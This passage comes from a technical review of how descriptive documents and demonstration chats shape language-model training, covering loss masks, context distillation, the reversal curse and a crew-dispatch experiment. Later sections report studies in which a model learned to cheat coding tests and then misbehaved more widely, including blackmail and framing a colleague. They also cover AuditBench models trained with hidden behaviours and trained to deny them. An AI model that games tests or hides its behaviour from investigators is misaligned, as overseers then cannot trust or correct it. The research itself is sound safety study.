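Measures that use only the texts avoid the problem, but they leave out differences between models. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares copies of a model at each of two sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. They trained on separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then answered questions that required combining two of those facts. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for copies with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 for copies with 410 million. The texts, the questions and the number of inference steps were the same for all copies of a given size, so they can't explain the spread within that size.

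A measure taken from the model can also miss an effect that appears only later. In the toy model with two parameters, the gradient similarity between Zibble's rule and a question about Zibble is zero until the model has practised applying rules, but a rule stored before that practice becomes usable after it. A developer using gradient similarity to decide whether the rule was worth including would have to compute it after the practice, when the training data had already been chosen.

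## Which tokens are scored in training, and whether that draws the line

The training code sets which tokens will be scored, so a developer can know this in advance without measuring any distances. Training on documents usually scores every token, while fine-tuning on chats often scores only the assistant's reply. This suggests defining a text as a description if the model learns to write all of it, and as a demonstration if the model learns to write only a response to the rest.

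### The masked loss

To leave tokens out of the loss, developers multiply each term by a mask mₜ, which is 1 for a scored token and 0 for a masked one:

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁ ; θ)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for masking prompts, which is that an assistant should learn to answer users rather than predict their questions. It adds that scoring the prompts can lead the assistant to memorise them. In experiments with Python 4, an invented dialect of Python, Baines and colleagues scored every token of the documents about the dialect, but only the assistant's turn in the later coding exercises.

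The table applies both practices to the Zibble texts.

| Text | Scored in document training | Scored in chat fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Statement of the rule | The whole sentence | The whole sentence in a reply, nothing in a prompt |
| (b) Source code | All the code | All the code in a reply, nothing in a prompt |
| (c) "Zibble(4) = 11" | The whole equation | "11", if the rest is the prompt |
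| (d) Chat about Zibble of 4 | The question and "11" | "11" |
| (e) Worked example | The rule, the working and "11" | Whatever part is in the reply |

The working definitions counted "Zibble(4) = 11" as both a description and a demonstration. Under this definition, it is a description if every token is scored and a demonstration if only the output is scored. With the probabilities used earlier, the loss on the whole equation is 5.99. If a mask covers "Zibble(4)" and "=", only the term for "11" remains, so the loss is 3.00 and the model is trained only to give the output.

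The mask also determines whose behaviour a model imitates, so the same chats can demonstrate two different behaviours. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes fine-tuning on real conversations with only the user's turns scored, which produces a model that plays the user. Applied to text (d), this mask would teach a model to ask for Zibble of 4 instead of answering. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also trained models on the user's side of conversations and found that this worked better than prompting an ordinary assistant to act as a user.

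### What masked tokens contribute

A masked token has no term of its own in the loss, but it still affects training. The model computes an internal representation hₛ for the token at each position s and uses it, through a mechanism called attention, when processing later tokens. Even if "11" is the only scored token in the chat, its probability depends on how the model represented "Zibble" in the question. The gradient of the loss with respect to hₛ is therefore usually not zero, and a training step changes the parameters that produced hₛ. This trains the model to process the question in a way that makes "11" more likely, but not to write the question itself.

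Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, make this point about gradients and report a comparison in which only the mask changed. They trained models to judge whether a passage was relevant to a query, using reasoning written by a larger model. One version of Qwen3-8B learned to write both the reasoning and the verdict, while another trained on the same text with the reasoning masked. Both had to write their own reasoning in the test. The average ranking score over twelve subject areas was 31.5 out of 100 with the reasoning scored in training and 30.3 with it masked.

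Singh and colleagues' own method also masked the reasoning, but moved the first half of it into the prompt and removed any sentences in that half that stated the verdict. This raised the score to 34.2. For this model, the position and filtering of the reasoning mattered more than whether training scored it. Their results don't show how much of the gain came from the filtering.

### Weights between 0 and 1

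A mask can give tokens partial weight. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish chat model trained with a weight of 0.2 on prompt tokens and full weight on the assistant's tokens. Under the proposed definition, it is unclear whether such a model learns to write the prompt or only to respond to it.

Researchers have studied these weights because they may improve training. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for the weight on prompts, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024. In 60 runs, they tested ten weights from 0 to 1 on two Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three datasets. The weight had a statistically significant effect only for the dataset with short replies, which averaged 8% of the length of their prompts. The best weight for that dataset, estimated from a fitted curve, was about 0.24, but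 a weight near 1 worked best on tests that called for long answers, improving scores by around 20 percentage points.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared masking the instructions with scoring them fully. Scoring them helped most when instructions were long and replies short, or when there were few examples. On one dataset, scoring the instructions raised a Llama 2 model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, which has about a thousand carefully chosen examples, the win rate stayed at about 33%. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. Models trained to predict the instructions too had a higher training loss but a lower loss on new data, and their answers copied the training replies less closely.

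Both papers used models that are now old, but a larger study has since supported the idea that full masking is not always best. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights on prompts and replies separately, training 525 models from five base models and three datasets. The usual mask, with 0 for prompts and 1 for replies, did not give the best average score for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Giving both full weight, as in document training, was best for one. The best weights improved on the usual mask by 6.55% on average, but this figure probably overstates the benefit because it compares the best of 35 settings with a single fixed one.

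In these results, the weight on prompts acts more like a setting that limits overfitting, and its best value depends on the data and the test. If the mask separated descriptions from demonstrations, raising that weight from 0 to 1 would gradually turn a set of chats into descriptions, and none of the results suggests such a change. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that training on the prompts alone often produced models that followed instructions better than the base model.

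Some masks aren't based on the division between prompt and reply. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) proposes masking tokens where the model is very uncertain or where its predictions differ greatly from a reference model's. Such a mask could cover one word in a statement of Zibble's rule while the other words are still scored.

### Different texts with the same mask

The definition also fails when two clearly different kinds of text have the same mask. Meinke and Evans left the prompt empty for their descriptions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, replaced every instruction in LIMA with an empty string and trained models on the replies. Training scores the text after an empty prompt in both cases, even though the descriptions are general statements about, say, questions on body parts, and the replies are answers to particular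 users.

Training on replies alone worked surprisingly well. A Llama 2 model trained this way won 43.3% of comparisons with a version trained on both instructions and replies, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Hewitt and colleagues explain this by showing that the base models could already match replies to instructions. Before fine-tuning, the Llama 2 model gave the right reply a higher probability than a reply to another instruction 80.4% of the time. Training on replies then made replies in general more likely.

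This explanation would not extend to Zibble. Pretraining contains nothing about the function, so training a model to write "11" after an empty prompt gives it no way to connect the number with Zibble of 4. A statement of the rule after an empty prompt at least contains the name Zibble. Both records have the same mask and an empty prompt, so they differ in their content.

Masked tags cause a similar problem. Slocum and colleagues put them before their synthetic documents, and *Shallow Beliefs* also uses them. A masked tag followed by a scored document has the same pattern as a masked question followed by a scored answer, so the proposed definition would make every tagged document a demonstration of how to respond to the tag. Nobody would conclude that an article about cake temperatures stops being a description because a developer added a tag, although the reading isn't absurd, since one purpose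 of the tag is to stop a model from bringing up the documents' content elsewhere. A defender could make an exception for tags because they carry no information about the topic, but then the distinction would depend on content rather than on the mask.

### Descriptions in the prompt

A developer can also put a description in a masked prompt and score a demonstration after it. The prompt might state Zibble's rule and ask for Zibble of 7, with "17" as the only scored token. This trains the model to apply a rule given in the prompt but not to state it, and the model may still fail when the prompt leaves the rule out.

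Context distillation is a way to remove the rule. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the basic method, in which a "teacher" model answers questions with some text in its prompt, and a "student", initially the same model, learns to give those answers without the text. The paper suggests safety instructions as a natural use. In the simplest version, which *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* tests, a developer generates an answer with an instruction in the prompt, deletes the instruction and fine-tunes on what is left. For Zibble, the teacher would see the rule and answer 17, and the student would train only on the question and "17".

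Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write its own answers, again without the text in its prompt. Training then makes the student's probabilities for each token more like the teacher's, by reducing the quantity

Σ_y p_student(y | x) ln [p_student(y | x) / p_teacher(y | c, x)],

where c is the text only the teacher sees, x is the question with any answer so far, and y runs over possible next tokens. Suppose the student gives 17 a probability of 0.2 and 14 a probability of 0.8, while the teacher, having read the rule, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is then 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

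One experiment used a prompt to improve answers to medical questions. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 59.4% without the prompt and 66.4% with it. Without the prompt, it scored 71.0% after the older form of context distillation and 76.3% after the new one. On a safety task, the two forms gave similar scores, 83.3% and 83.1%, compared with 69.5% with the prompt. The training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so practice on that type of question may account for some of the improvement over the prompt.

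In context distillation, the description is neither scored nor masked, because it never appears in the student's training text. The student trains on demonstrations, whether we classify the text by its content or by which tokens are masked. Yet the description determined what those demonstrations contain, and a developer might reasonably say that the method teaches the model its system prompt. Anyone who claims that descriptions work better than demonstrations therefore has to specify whether they mean the text a model trains on or the text used to produce it. Distilling a description into the student may also have a different effect from putting it in the prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the original text back in the prompt after distillation can make the student perform worse.

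### The same framing in prompts and in documents

*Shallow Beliefs* compares stating an idea in prompts with stating it in scored documents. In its experiments, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Learning to cheat made the model misbehave more widely, in tests that included opportunities for blackmail and for framing a colleague. In some runs, the prompt included a statement such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", a technique called inoculation prompting. The statement was unscored context for the model's answers.

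In other runs, the model first trained on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards it spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under adversarial questioning. The models that learned to cheat scored as follows on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1.

| Where the favourable framing appeared | Misalignment after learning to cheat |
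|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| In the prompt during reinforcement learning | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |
| In documents before reinforcement learning | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

The framing helped when it was unscored context and did harm when the model learned to write it, which would support the mask as a dividing line if the two versions differed only in scoring. But the prompt was in the model's context while it learned to cheat, whereas the documents came earlier, were far longer and had a different format. Adding an inoculation prompt for models that had trained on the documents still reduced misalignment, although one wording was unreliable. So the presence of the framing during reinforcement learning may be what mattered.

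In another experiment, scored documents also influenced later training. About 19,000 documents linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their outcomes. A model trained on them gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This would explain why the favourable documents failed, without any appeal to the mask. The evidence comes from one model and one set of coding problems.

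### What the mask separates

The mask precisely separates tokens that a model learns to write from tokens that it only learns to use, but people mean a different distinction when they contrast descriptions with demonstrations. A chat about Zibble still shows an assistant answering 11 if a developer unmasks the question, and masking a statement of the rule doesn't stop it from stating the rule. When researchers compare articles with sample chats, training scores both the statements in the articles and the replies in the chats.

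Cook and colleagues defined two losses that both score the text following an unscored context. The scored text is an instruction in one loss and a solution in the other, so a reader has to know what that text contains to tell the losses apart.

### Counting scored tokens

Loss masks make it hard to match the amount of training in any experiment that compares documents with chats. In the main experiments of Baines and colleagues, models chose crews for trading ships. Each demonstration was 300 to 1,200 tokens long, but the loss covered only the assistant's reply, about 2% of those tokens. The documents were plain text, presumably with every token scored, as in the Python 4 experiments. That would give a document about fifty times as many scored tokens as a demonstration of the same length.

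Suppose, for example, that every document and every chat has 600 tokens, with 12 of them scored in each chat.

| Matched on | Documents | Chats | Scored tokens in documents | Scored tokens in chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6 million | 120,000 |
| Scored tokens | 10,000 | 500,000 | 6 million | 6 million |

Counting only the scored tokens can change how a result looks. Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting demonstrations could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. They gave the size of those demonstrations as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. If 2% of those tokens were scored, the model learned to write only about 900 to 1,600 of them.

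Scored tokens are not a fair unit of comparison either. A reply that names a crew may settle which rule the assistant followed, while most words in an article don't settle this. The masked part of a demonstration also affects the gradient, though it isn't scored. Training programs often divide the loss by the number of scored tokens, as Singh and colleagues did. If a chat has 12 scored tokens and a document has 600, each scored token in a batch of chats then counts fifty times as much as one in a batch of the same number of documents, which offsets the documents' larger number of scored tokens.

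Using the same masking rule in both arms of an experiment does not ensure that they have the same number of scored tokens. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares training on answers alone with training on reasoning and answers, for mathematics problems in Bangla, and masks the prompts in both arms so that masking cannot explain the difference in results. But the replies with reasoning are longer, so they contain more scored tokens. A researcher comparing articles with chats could run the experiment twice, matching total tokens in one version and scored tokens in the other. If the articles gave better results only when total tokens were matched, the difference in scored tokens could be the reason.

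## Whether wording and format account for the difference

A comparison between articles and chats would still be unfair if both had the same number of scored tokens, because one usually looks more like the test. Suppose a researcher tests a model by asking "What is Zibble of 7?" in a chat. The sample chat about Zibble of 4 is much closer to this test in wording and layout than a statement of Zibble's rule is. If the model does better after training on the chat than on the rule, this may be because the chat shows the behaviour or only because it resembles the test.

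Wording can favour descriptions too, since training may simply link the words "Pangolin" and "German". Descriptions could therefore succeed because key words were paired, just as demonstrations could succeed because of a shared template.

### Descriptions against a pattern of refusals

In 2023, Meinke and Evans made an early attempt to measure what descriptions add and to rule out word matching as the cause.

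Their refusal task used 16 body parts and 16 objects. In each of 20 training runs, they held out four body parts and four objects at random and trained Llama-2 7B Chat on demonstrations of the other 24. Every refusal began with "Sorry" and every piece of advice with "Sure". The eight held-out items appeared only in descriptions, with 200 paraphrases for each. The descriptions called for advice on two of the body parts and two of the objects, and for refusals on the other four, so a general shift towards refusing or advising would cancel out.

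The test questions about held-out items followed the same templates as the demonstrations, with slight variations. On these questions, models trained only on the demonstrations gave the response that fitted the pattern 95% of the time, and their median probability for "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts.

To measure the effect of the descriptions, Meinke and Evans compared two models that had trained on the same demonstrations, only one of which had also trained on descriptions:

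effect = s × [ln(p(Sure) / p(Sorry)) with descriptions − ln(p(Sure) / p(Sorry)) without]

Here s is +1 if the description calls for advice and −1 if it calls for a refusal, so a positive effect is always a shift in the direction described. The average effect was 0.58 nats (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94), which is the 1.8-fold rise in the odds mentioned earlier. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 raises a probability of 1% to about 1.8%. The paper's figure is 3%, but that would require a shift of 1.12 nats, which is outside the confidence interval. Even with the higher figure, Meinke and Evans considered the effect too weak to matter much in practice.

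The effect is hard to attribute to copying, because the sample sentence given to GPT-4 to guide its paraphrases said that chatbots should refuse to answer, and did not contain "Sorry". But a model could still have associated a body part with refusing, and refusing with "Sorry".

### Teacher profiles and the controls for word matching

The second task allowed more controls. Meinke and Evans trained models on 300 short profiles of teachers. Each profile followed a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:" and began with "Male" or "Female". In some runs, about 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women, and in others the proportions were reversed. The descriptions covered six countries that were not in the profiles. They stated that almost all teachers in a given country were men, or that almost all were women.

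Word matching is a greater risk here because a description can contain the same word that begins a profile. Meinke and Evans therefore used affirmative statements of the fact for half the paraphrases and denials of its opposite for the other half, as in "There are scarcely any male teachers present in [COUNTRY]". Words for men and for women then appeared about equally often with each country's name, whether its teachers were described as mostly men or mostly women.

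The descriptions shifted the log odds by 0.52 nats for the largest GPT-3 model and by 1.46 for Llama-2 7B. If the profiles alone produced an estimate of 20% women in a country, these shifts would raise it to 30% and 52%, respectively. If the descriptions fully determined the estimate, it would be about 90%.

The controls each removed one way for exact words to produce the effect. The table gives the effects in nats.

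| Version | Change from the original | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Cities in the test | Test prompts named capital cities, not countries | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| No country name | Descriptions named only a country's largest cities | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| No gender word | Descriptions said "men" and "women", not "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Reordered profiles | Profiles began with the teacher's name, followed by the gender | Not run | 0.87 |

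The last control is the most demanding, because a name like "Juan" at the start of a profile largely determines the gender before the word "Male" appears. The descriptions contained no teachers' names, yet they changed which names the model wrote. Meinke and Evans ran this control only on Llama-2 7B, because it required sampling 1,000 profiles per country.

These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the models repeated a word they had seen next to a country's name, but not a chain of associations. Pretraining has already linked Rome with Italy, "women" with "female", and "Juan" with men, so a model could follow these links from the description to the answer without treating the description as a claim about teachers. Each control also removed only one link. The version without gender words, for example, still named the country.

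The smaller effects are also hard to interpret. In Llama-2 7B, the effect fell by about three-quarters when the test named capital cities, which suggests that much of it depended on the exact words. But a statement about a country's teachers doesn't strictly imply anything about teachers in its capital, so even a model that reasoned well might have shifted less. In the smallest GPT-3 model, removing the gender words reduced the effect from 0.31 nats to 0.02. The effect was 0.31 again when the training data also included descriptions that agreed with the demonstrations.

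One result fits neither explanation. In a third task, descriptions of the weather in particular months shifted predictions by 0.34 nats. When Meinke and Evans used years instead of months, the effect over four runs was −0.01, which they could not explain. The descriptions should have paired years with weather words in the same way as months.

Meinke and Evans concluded that descriptions influenced the models less than demonstrations did. However, every test prompt in the teacher task began with "Teacher from", just as the demonstrations did. This shared template is a problem for the comparison, because prompts such as "Most teachers in Italy are" would have given the descriptions the advantage instead. It is not a problem for the finding that descriptions had some effect, since both models in each pair were tested on the same prompts.

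### Word order in descriptions

The wording of a description can determine whether a model follows it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions. One dataset put the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). Both also included demonstrations for 1,000 of the questions. On the remaining 100, models scored above 80% when trained with the question first and below 7% when trained with the answer first.

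Both sets of instructions are descriptions, with the same content and the same accompanying demonstrations, so the difference came from word order. But as with the Quokka chatbot, each instruction contained the reply itself. The high score shows that a model could recall a reply it had seen after a question, but it does not show that the model could apply a general rule.

The paper's main experiment used facts about invented people. After training on sentences like "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when a prompt mentioned the work. When the training sentences put the name first, the model never gave the right name, which was no more probable than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, because they all kept the original order.

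The next-token loss may explain why order matters. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" raises the probability of the title after the name, but the loss has no term for predicting the name from the title. Grosse and colleagues found a similar dependence on order when they used influence functions to trace models' answers to training text.

Other ways of training weaken the effect. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping chosen strings such as names intact, and found that this greatly improved performance on reversed questions. The facts were the same, so the failure seems to come from learning to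 predict text in only one direction.

Word order could affect the result of any experiment with descriptions. In the refusal task, Meinke and Evans asked GPT-4 to mention the topic early in each sentence, so the topic came before the instruction to answer or refuse, as it came before the reply in the test. If they had asked for the opposite order, they might have found no effect and concluded that descriptions don't work.

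### The same sentences in training and in the prompt

A model may draw the right conclusion from a sentence in its prompt even if it fails to do so after training on that sentence. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts about invented people from *The Reversal Curse*. With all the training sentences in its prompt, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on them, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names offered.

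The model did worse than guessing because it always favored names it had learned to predict in training, whatever the question. It had learned which names tend to follow a description of a person, a pattern in how the training sentences were arranged.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write rephrasings of the training data and inferences from it, including reversals, and added these to the data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset worked about as well as putting the original sentences in the prompt. The additions made explicit what the originals already implied. This is strong evidence that the form of the original sentences had been the obstacle, though the added text was also more similar to the test items.

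Wording did not always determine the result. Another dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with invented words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this dataset. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might work out that eagles are birds from a separate statement that eagles have wings. An isolated sentence about Zibble comes with no related facts, so experiments with isolated facts may exaggerate how much wording matters.

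The model also generalised better when Lampinen and colleagues split the enlarged documents into sentences and used them as separate training examples. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence when the text before it makes it easy to predict. The worked example for Zibble could have this problem, because the working comes before "11".

### Associations and statements

A model's predictions can still link key words when a sentence denies the connection between them. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained models on invented facts, such as Copperton being the capital of Andoria. One set of texts stated each fact directly, in ten wordings. In the other set, a passage assigned colours to several cities and then gave the colour of Andoria's capital, so the reader had to infer which city it was.

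After training on the direct statements, Llama 3 8B assigned the right city almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" and "The capital city of Andoria is not". It answered simple questions perfectly but scored only 38.8% on questions that required combining two facts. After training on the indirect passages, it distinguished the two sentences and scored 92.5% on the combined questions. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 35.0% on the combined questions after training on the direct statements and 91.2% after training on the indirect passages.

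The two sets of texts convey the same fact in different ways, and neither shows a model answering a question. Yet their effects differed about as much as one might expect between descriptions and demonstrations. Wording was not the only difference, though, because each indirect passage also contained a small puzzle, and practice in solving puzzles may have helped.

If Meinke and Evans's models had ignored negation in this way, paraphrases such as "almost no teachers are women" would have counteracted the others, and the overall effect should have been close to zero. The effect was positive, which suggests the models took some account of what the sentences meant. However, the balance between words for men and women was only approximate, and even equal numbers would not cancel out if one kind appeared more often after the country's name and the other before it.

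Slocum and colleagues found that explicit warnings had little effect. They added a notice to the top of each synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make a language model believe something false. Models easily recognised the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but adding it to the training documents weakened belief only in the most implausible facts.

Models can also learn arbitrary associations. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The data gave one fact about each person, such as the city they lived in, and a second fact about only a fifth of them. In one version, the second fact was the city's language. In others, the two facts were paired arbitrarily, such as a person's sport with a kind of music.

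They then tested whether the models could predict the missing second facts. The score was the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, with 0 for first place, so guessing would give 4.5. For real cities and languages, the averages were between 0 and 0.13. For the arbitrary pairings, half of the 20 averages were below 1, and the worst was 4.55. Scores near 2 are weak evidence, because a model that knew only that the answer was a kind of music and not a sport would average 2. But some models had clearly learned the arbitrary pairings, and Huang and colleagues report that four people per pairing could be enough for a model to learn it.

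They call these predictions hallucinations when the two facts have no causal connection. But the training data contained no exceptions to the pairings, so a person with no other information might make the same guesses. The experiment shows that a model can predict one fact from another without a stated rule or any reason for doing so. The descriptions of Pangolin may have worked the same way.

### Documents rewritten as chats

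These experiments varied the wording of statements but not whether the statements appeared in documents or chats. Kutasov and colleagues changed the format while keeping the content nearly the same. They used several sets of documents about Claude's constitution. Some described a trait as one Anthropic wants Claude to have, others as one Claude tends to have or as a way Claude prefers to act. For each document, Claude wrote a user's question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer. The researchers then trained separate models on the documents and on the resulting chats.

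Every set of documents produced better results than the chats on tests of factual recall and hallucination about the constitution. On open-ended questions the gap was smaller and less consistent, though the documents still seemed slightly better. Resemblance to the tests cannot explain this result, because a chat's questions and answers look more like the tests than an article does.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining accustoms a model to taking in information from documents, whereas chats mostly teach it how to use information it already has. A chat containing unfamiliar information could teach the model that the information is true, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about the topic. They describe this as a hypothesis and say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

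The result is about format. The experiment mostly compares descriptions with other descriptions when the texts are classified by content, so it does not show that descriptions work better than demonstrations.

Kutasov and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues for the same finding, but the earlier result is more qualified. Slocum and colleagues generated new chats instead of converting documents. In one, a user asks for reading on professional baking and the assistant recommends an oven temperature of 450°F. The chats implanted false facts less well than documents did when training scored only the assistant's replies, but about equally well when it also scored the user's turns.

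That suggests the mask, not the chat format, caused the gap. If Kutasov and colleagues also scored only the replies, as is usual, masking may explain part of their result too. The improvement from scoring the user's turns also counts against the idea that chats teach a model that the assistant invents things, because training still scored the same replies. It is unclear why scoring the user's turns helped, since in the baking example the false temperature appears only in the reply.

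*The Future of Facts* (2026) also hints that replies are a poor place for new facts. Its experiments put every training sentence in a user's message. Putting the sentence in the assistant's reply to a masked question instead did not produce strong results. If only resemblance to the test mattered, the replies should have worked better, because the model has to state the facts as the assistant when tested.

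Chats can implant facts, however. Slocum and colleagues could not train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on plain documents, so they used chats, and the models came to accept the false facts strongly. Format made more difference when the training text included an instruction to pretend that the facts were true. The instruction weakened the implanted beliefs when it appeared at the top of a document, but prevented them entirely when it was the system prompt in a chat. They suggest that the model trained on chats learned to play a role, which it dropped when the test did not include the instruction.

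Some documents also work better than others. Slocum and colleagues found that articles, reports and similar documents worked better than plain explanatory text stating the same false facts, even with the number of tokens matched. Kutasov and colleagues got the best results from documents that imitated pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or that discussed the constitution in an open-ended way. They think variety of format was part of the reason.

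Slocum and colleagues found that replacing invented experts and institutions in the documents with real, well-known ones made no difference, and that realism mattered much less than stating the facts clearly and consistently. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, especially one that showed the model long technical passages. The technical documents may have done better there because their wording was closer to the test's, although the rewriting also made the documents more generic.

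### Two training routes in AuditBench

Researchers often change content and format together for practical reasons. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, so that others could test methods for uncovering them. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours in one of two ways.

| | Transcripts | Documents |
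|---|---|---|
| Content | An assistant displaying the behaviour | Reports of invented evaluations in which a model displayed it |
| Format | Chats with several turns | Running text |
| Amount | 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary chats | 40,000 documents |
| Scored tokens | Only the assistant's messages | Not limited to an assistant's messages |

Both routes produced the intended behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to admit to them. The models that had learned from documents still admitted to their behaviours more readily, and an AI investigator found those behaviours more easily. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that training on descriptions of a behaviour makes it easier to uncover than training on demonstrations alone. This is plausible because a model that has learned to write statements about its behaviour may repeat them when questioned.

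Format could also explain some of the difference. The investigator's most successful tool had the model continue plain text, with no user or assistant turns. This closely resembles training on documents, and the tool's advantage appeared mostly in models trained that way. With it, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models that had received the milder training against confessing. However, tools that used the chat format also helped more with document-trained models, so the resemblance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To separate the effect of format from the effect of using descriptions or demonstrations, researchers would need to present each in both formats.

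## Whether descriptive documents work because they contain examples

A simpler comparison is to train every model on documents and vary only whether the documents contain worked examples, which apply a rule to a particular case and give the result. Baines and colleagues did this with an invented set of rules for assigning crews to trading ships. If models learned the rules less well from documents without worked examples, the examples might also explain some of the success that other researchers credit to descriptions.

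### The dispatch task

The model acts as a dispatcher. It sees a trading run, with its difficulty, length and any specialty it requires, and several crews, each with a record and a price quote. It can choose the crew with the lowest total quote, which maximises profit, or follow the Charter, a set of rules that never mentions cost.

The Charter has seven clauses that can decide which crew gets a run. A crew qualifies if its skill rating at least matches the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs this week, and it has the specialty the run requires, if any. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs this year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals this quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry rank.

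Because the Charter ignores price, the researchers could set the quotes so that the two motives agreed or disagreed. In one sample chat, only a crew called Kest has enough skill for the run. Kest's quote is also the lowest, at 405 coins against 510 for the next cheapest. The assistant replies with only a single line assigning the run to Kest, which fits both motives.

Training had three stages. A pretrained model first read documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, or about dispatchers who maximise profit, mixed equally with ordinary text. A control model read only ordinary text. Each model then went through general instruction tuning, and finally trained on 8,192 chats that showed crew choices. The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of documents. The test used cases in which the motives disagreed, and each cell gives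 the percentage of choices that went to the Charter's crew and then to the cheapest. (The rest went to other crews or were unreadable.)

| Documents | All chats ambiguous | 2% of chats favour profit | 2% of chats favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| None (control) | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

When the chats were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 chats with ones that favoured profit cut Charter choices from 90% to 13%, not far above the control's 5%. The paper describes a reversal in both directions, but the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's.

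After the conflicting chats, the Charter model could still recite the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a Gemma 4 model. After the model was trained on ambiguous cases without written reasoning, the Charter documents gave it an advantage of only 8 points over the control. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the Charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

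About half the documents contained worked examples, so these results don't show that demonstrations work better than descriptions. The chats also came last and had the same format as the test.

### Clauses that appeared only in documents

A second experiment tests the role of examples more directly. This time every chat followed the Charter, but only five of the seven clauses ever decided the choice. The weekly limit and the deferral tie-break never did, although the documents covered them. Control and Charter models both learned the five clauses almost perfectly. In cases decided by the other two clauses, the control version of GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19% of the time and the Charter version 53%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%.

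Baines and colleagues then replaced the documents containing worked examples of those two clauses with the same number of tokens of "qualitative" documents, which discuss the rule without working through a case. The gain shrank, but it is unclear by how much. The paper says the gain was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in the Gemma model. Dividing by these numbers would make the gain larger, so each must be either the share of the gain that remained or the share that was lost.

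| Model | Control | Standard documents | Filtered, if the factor is the share that remained | Filtered, if the factor is the share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% | 44% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% | 30% | 33% |

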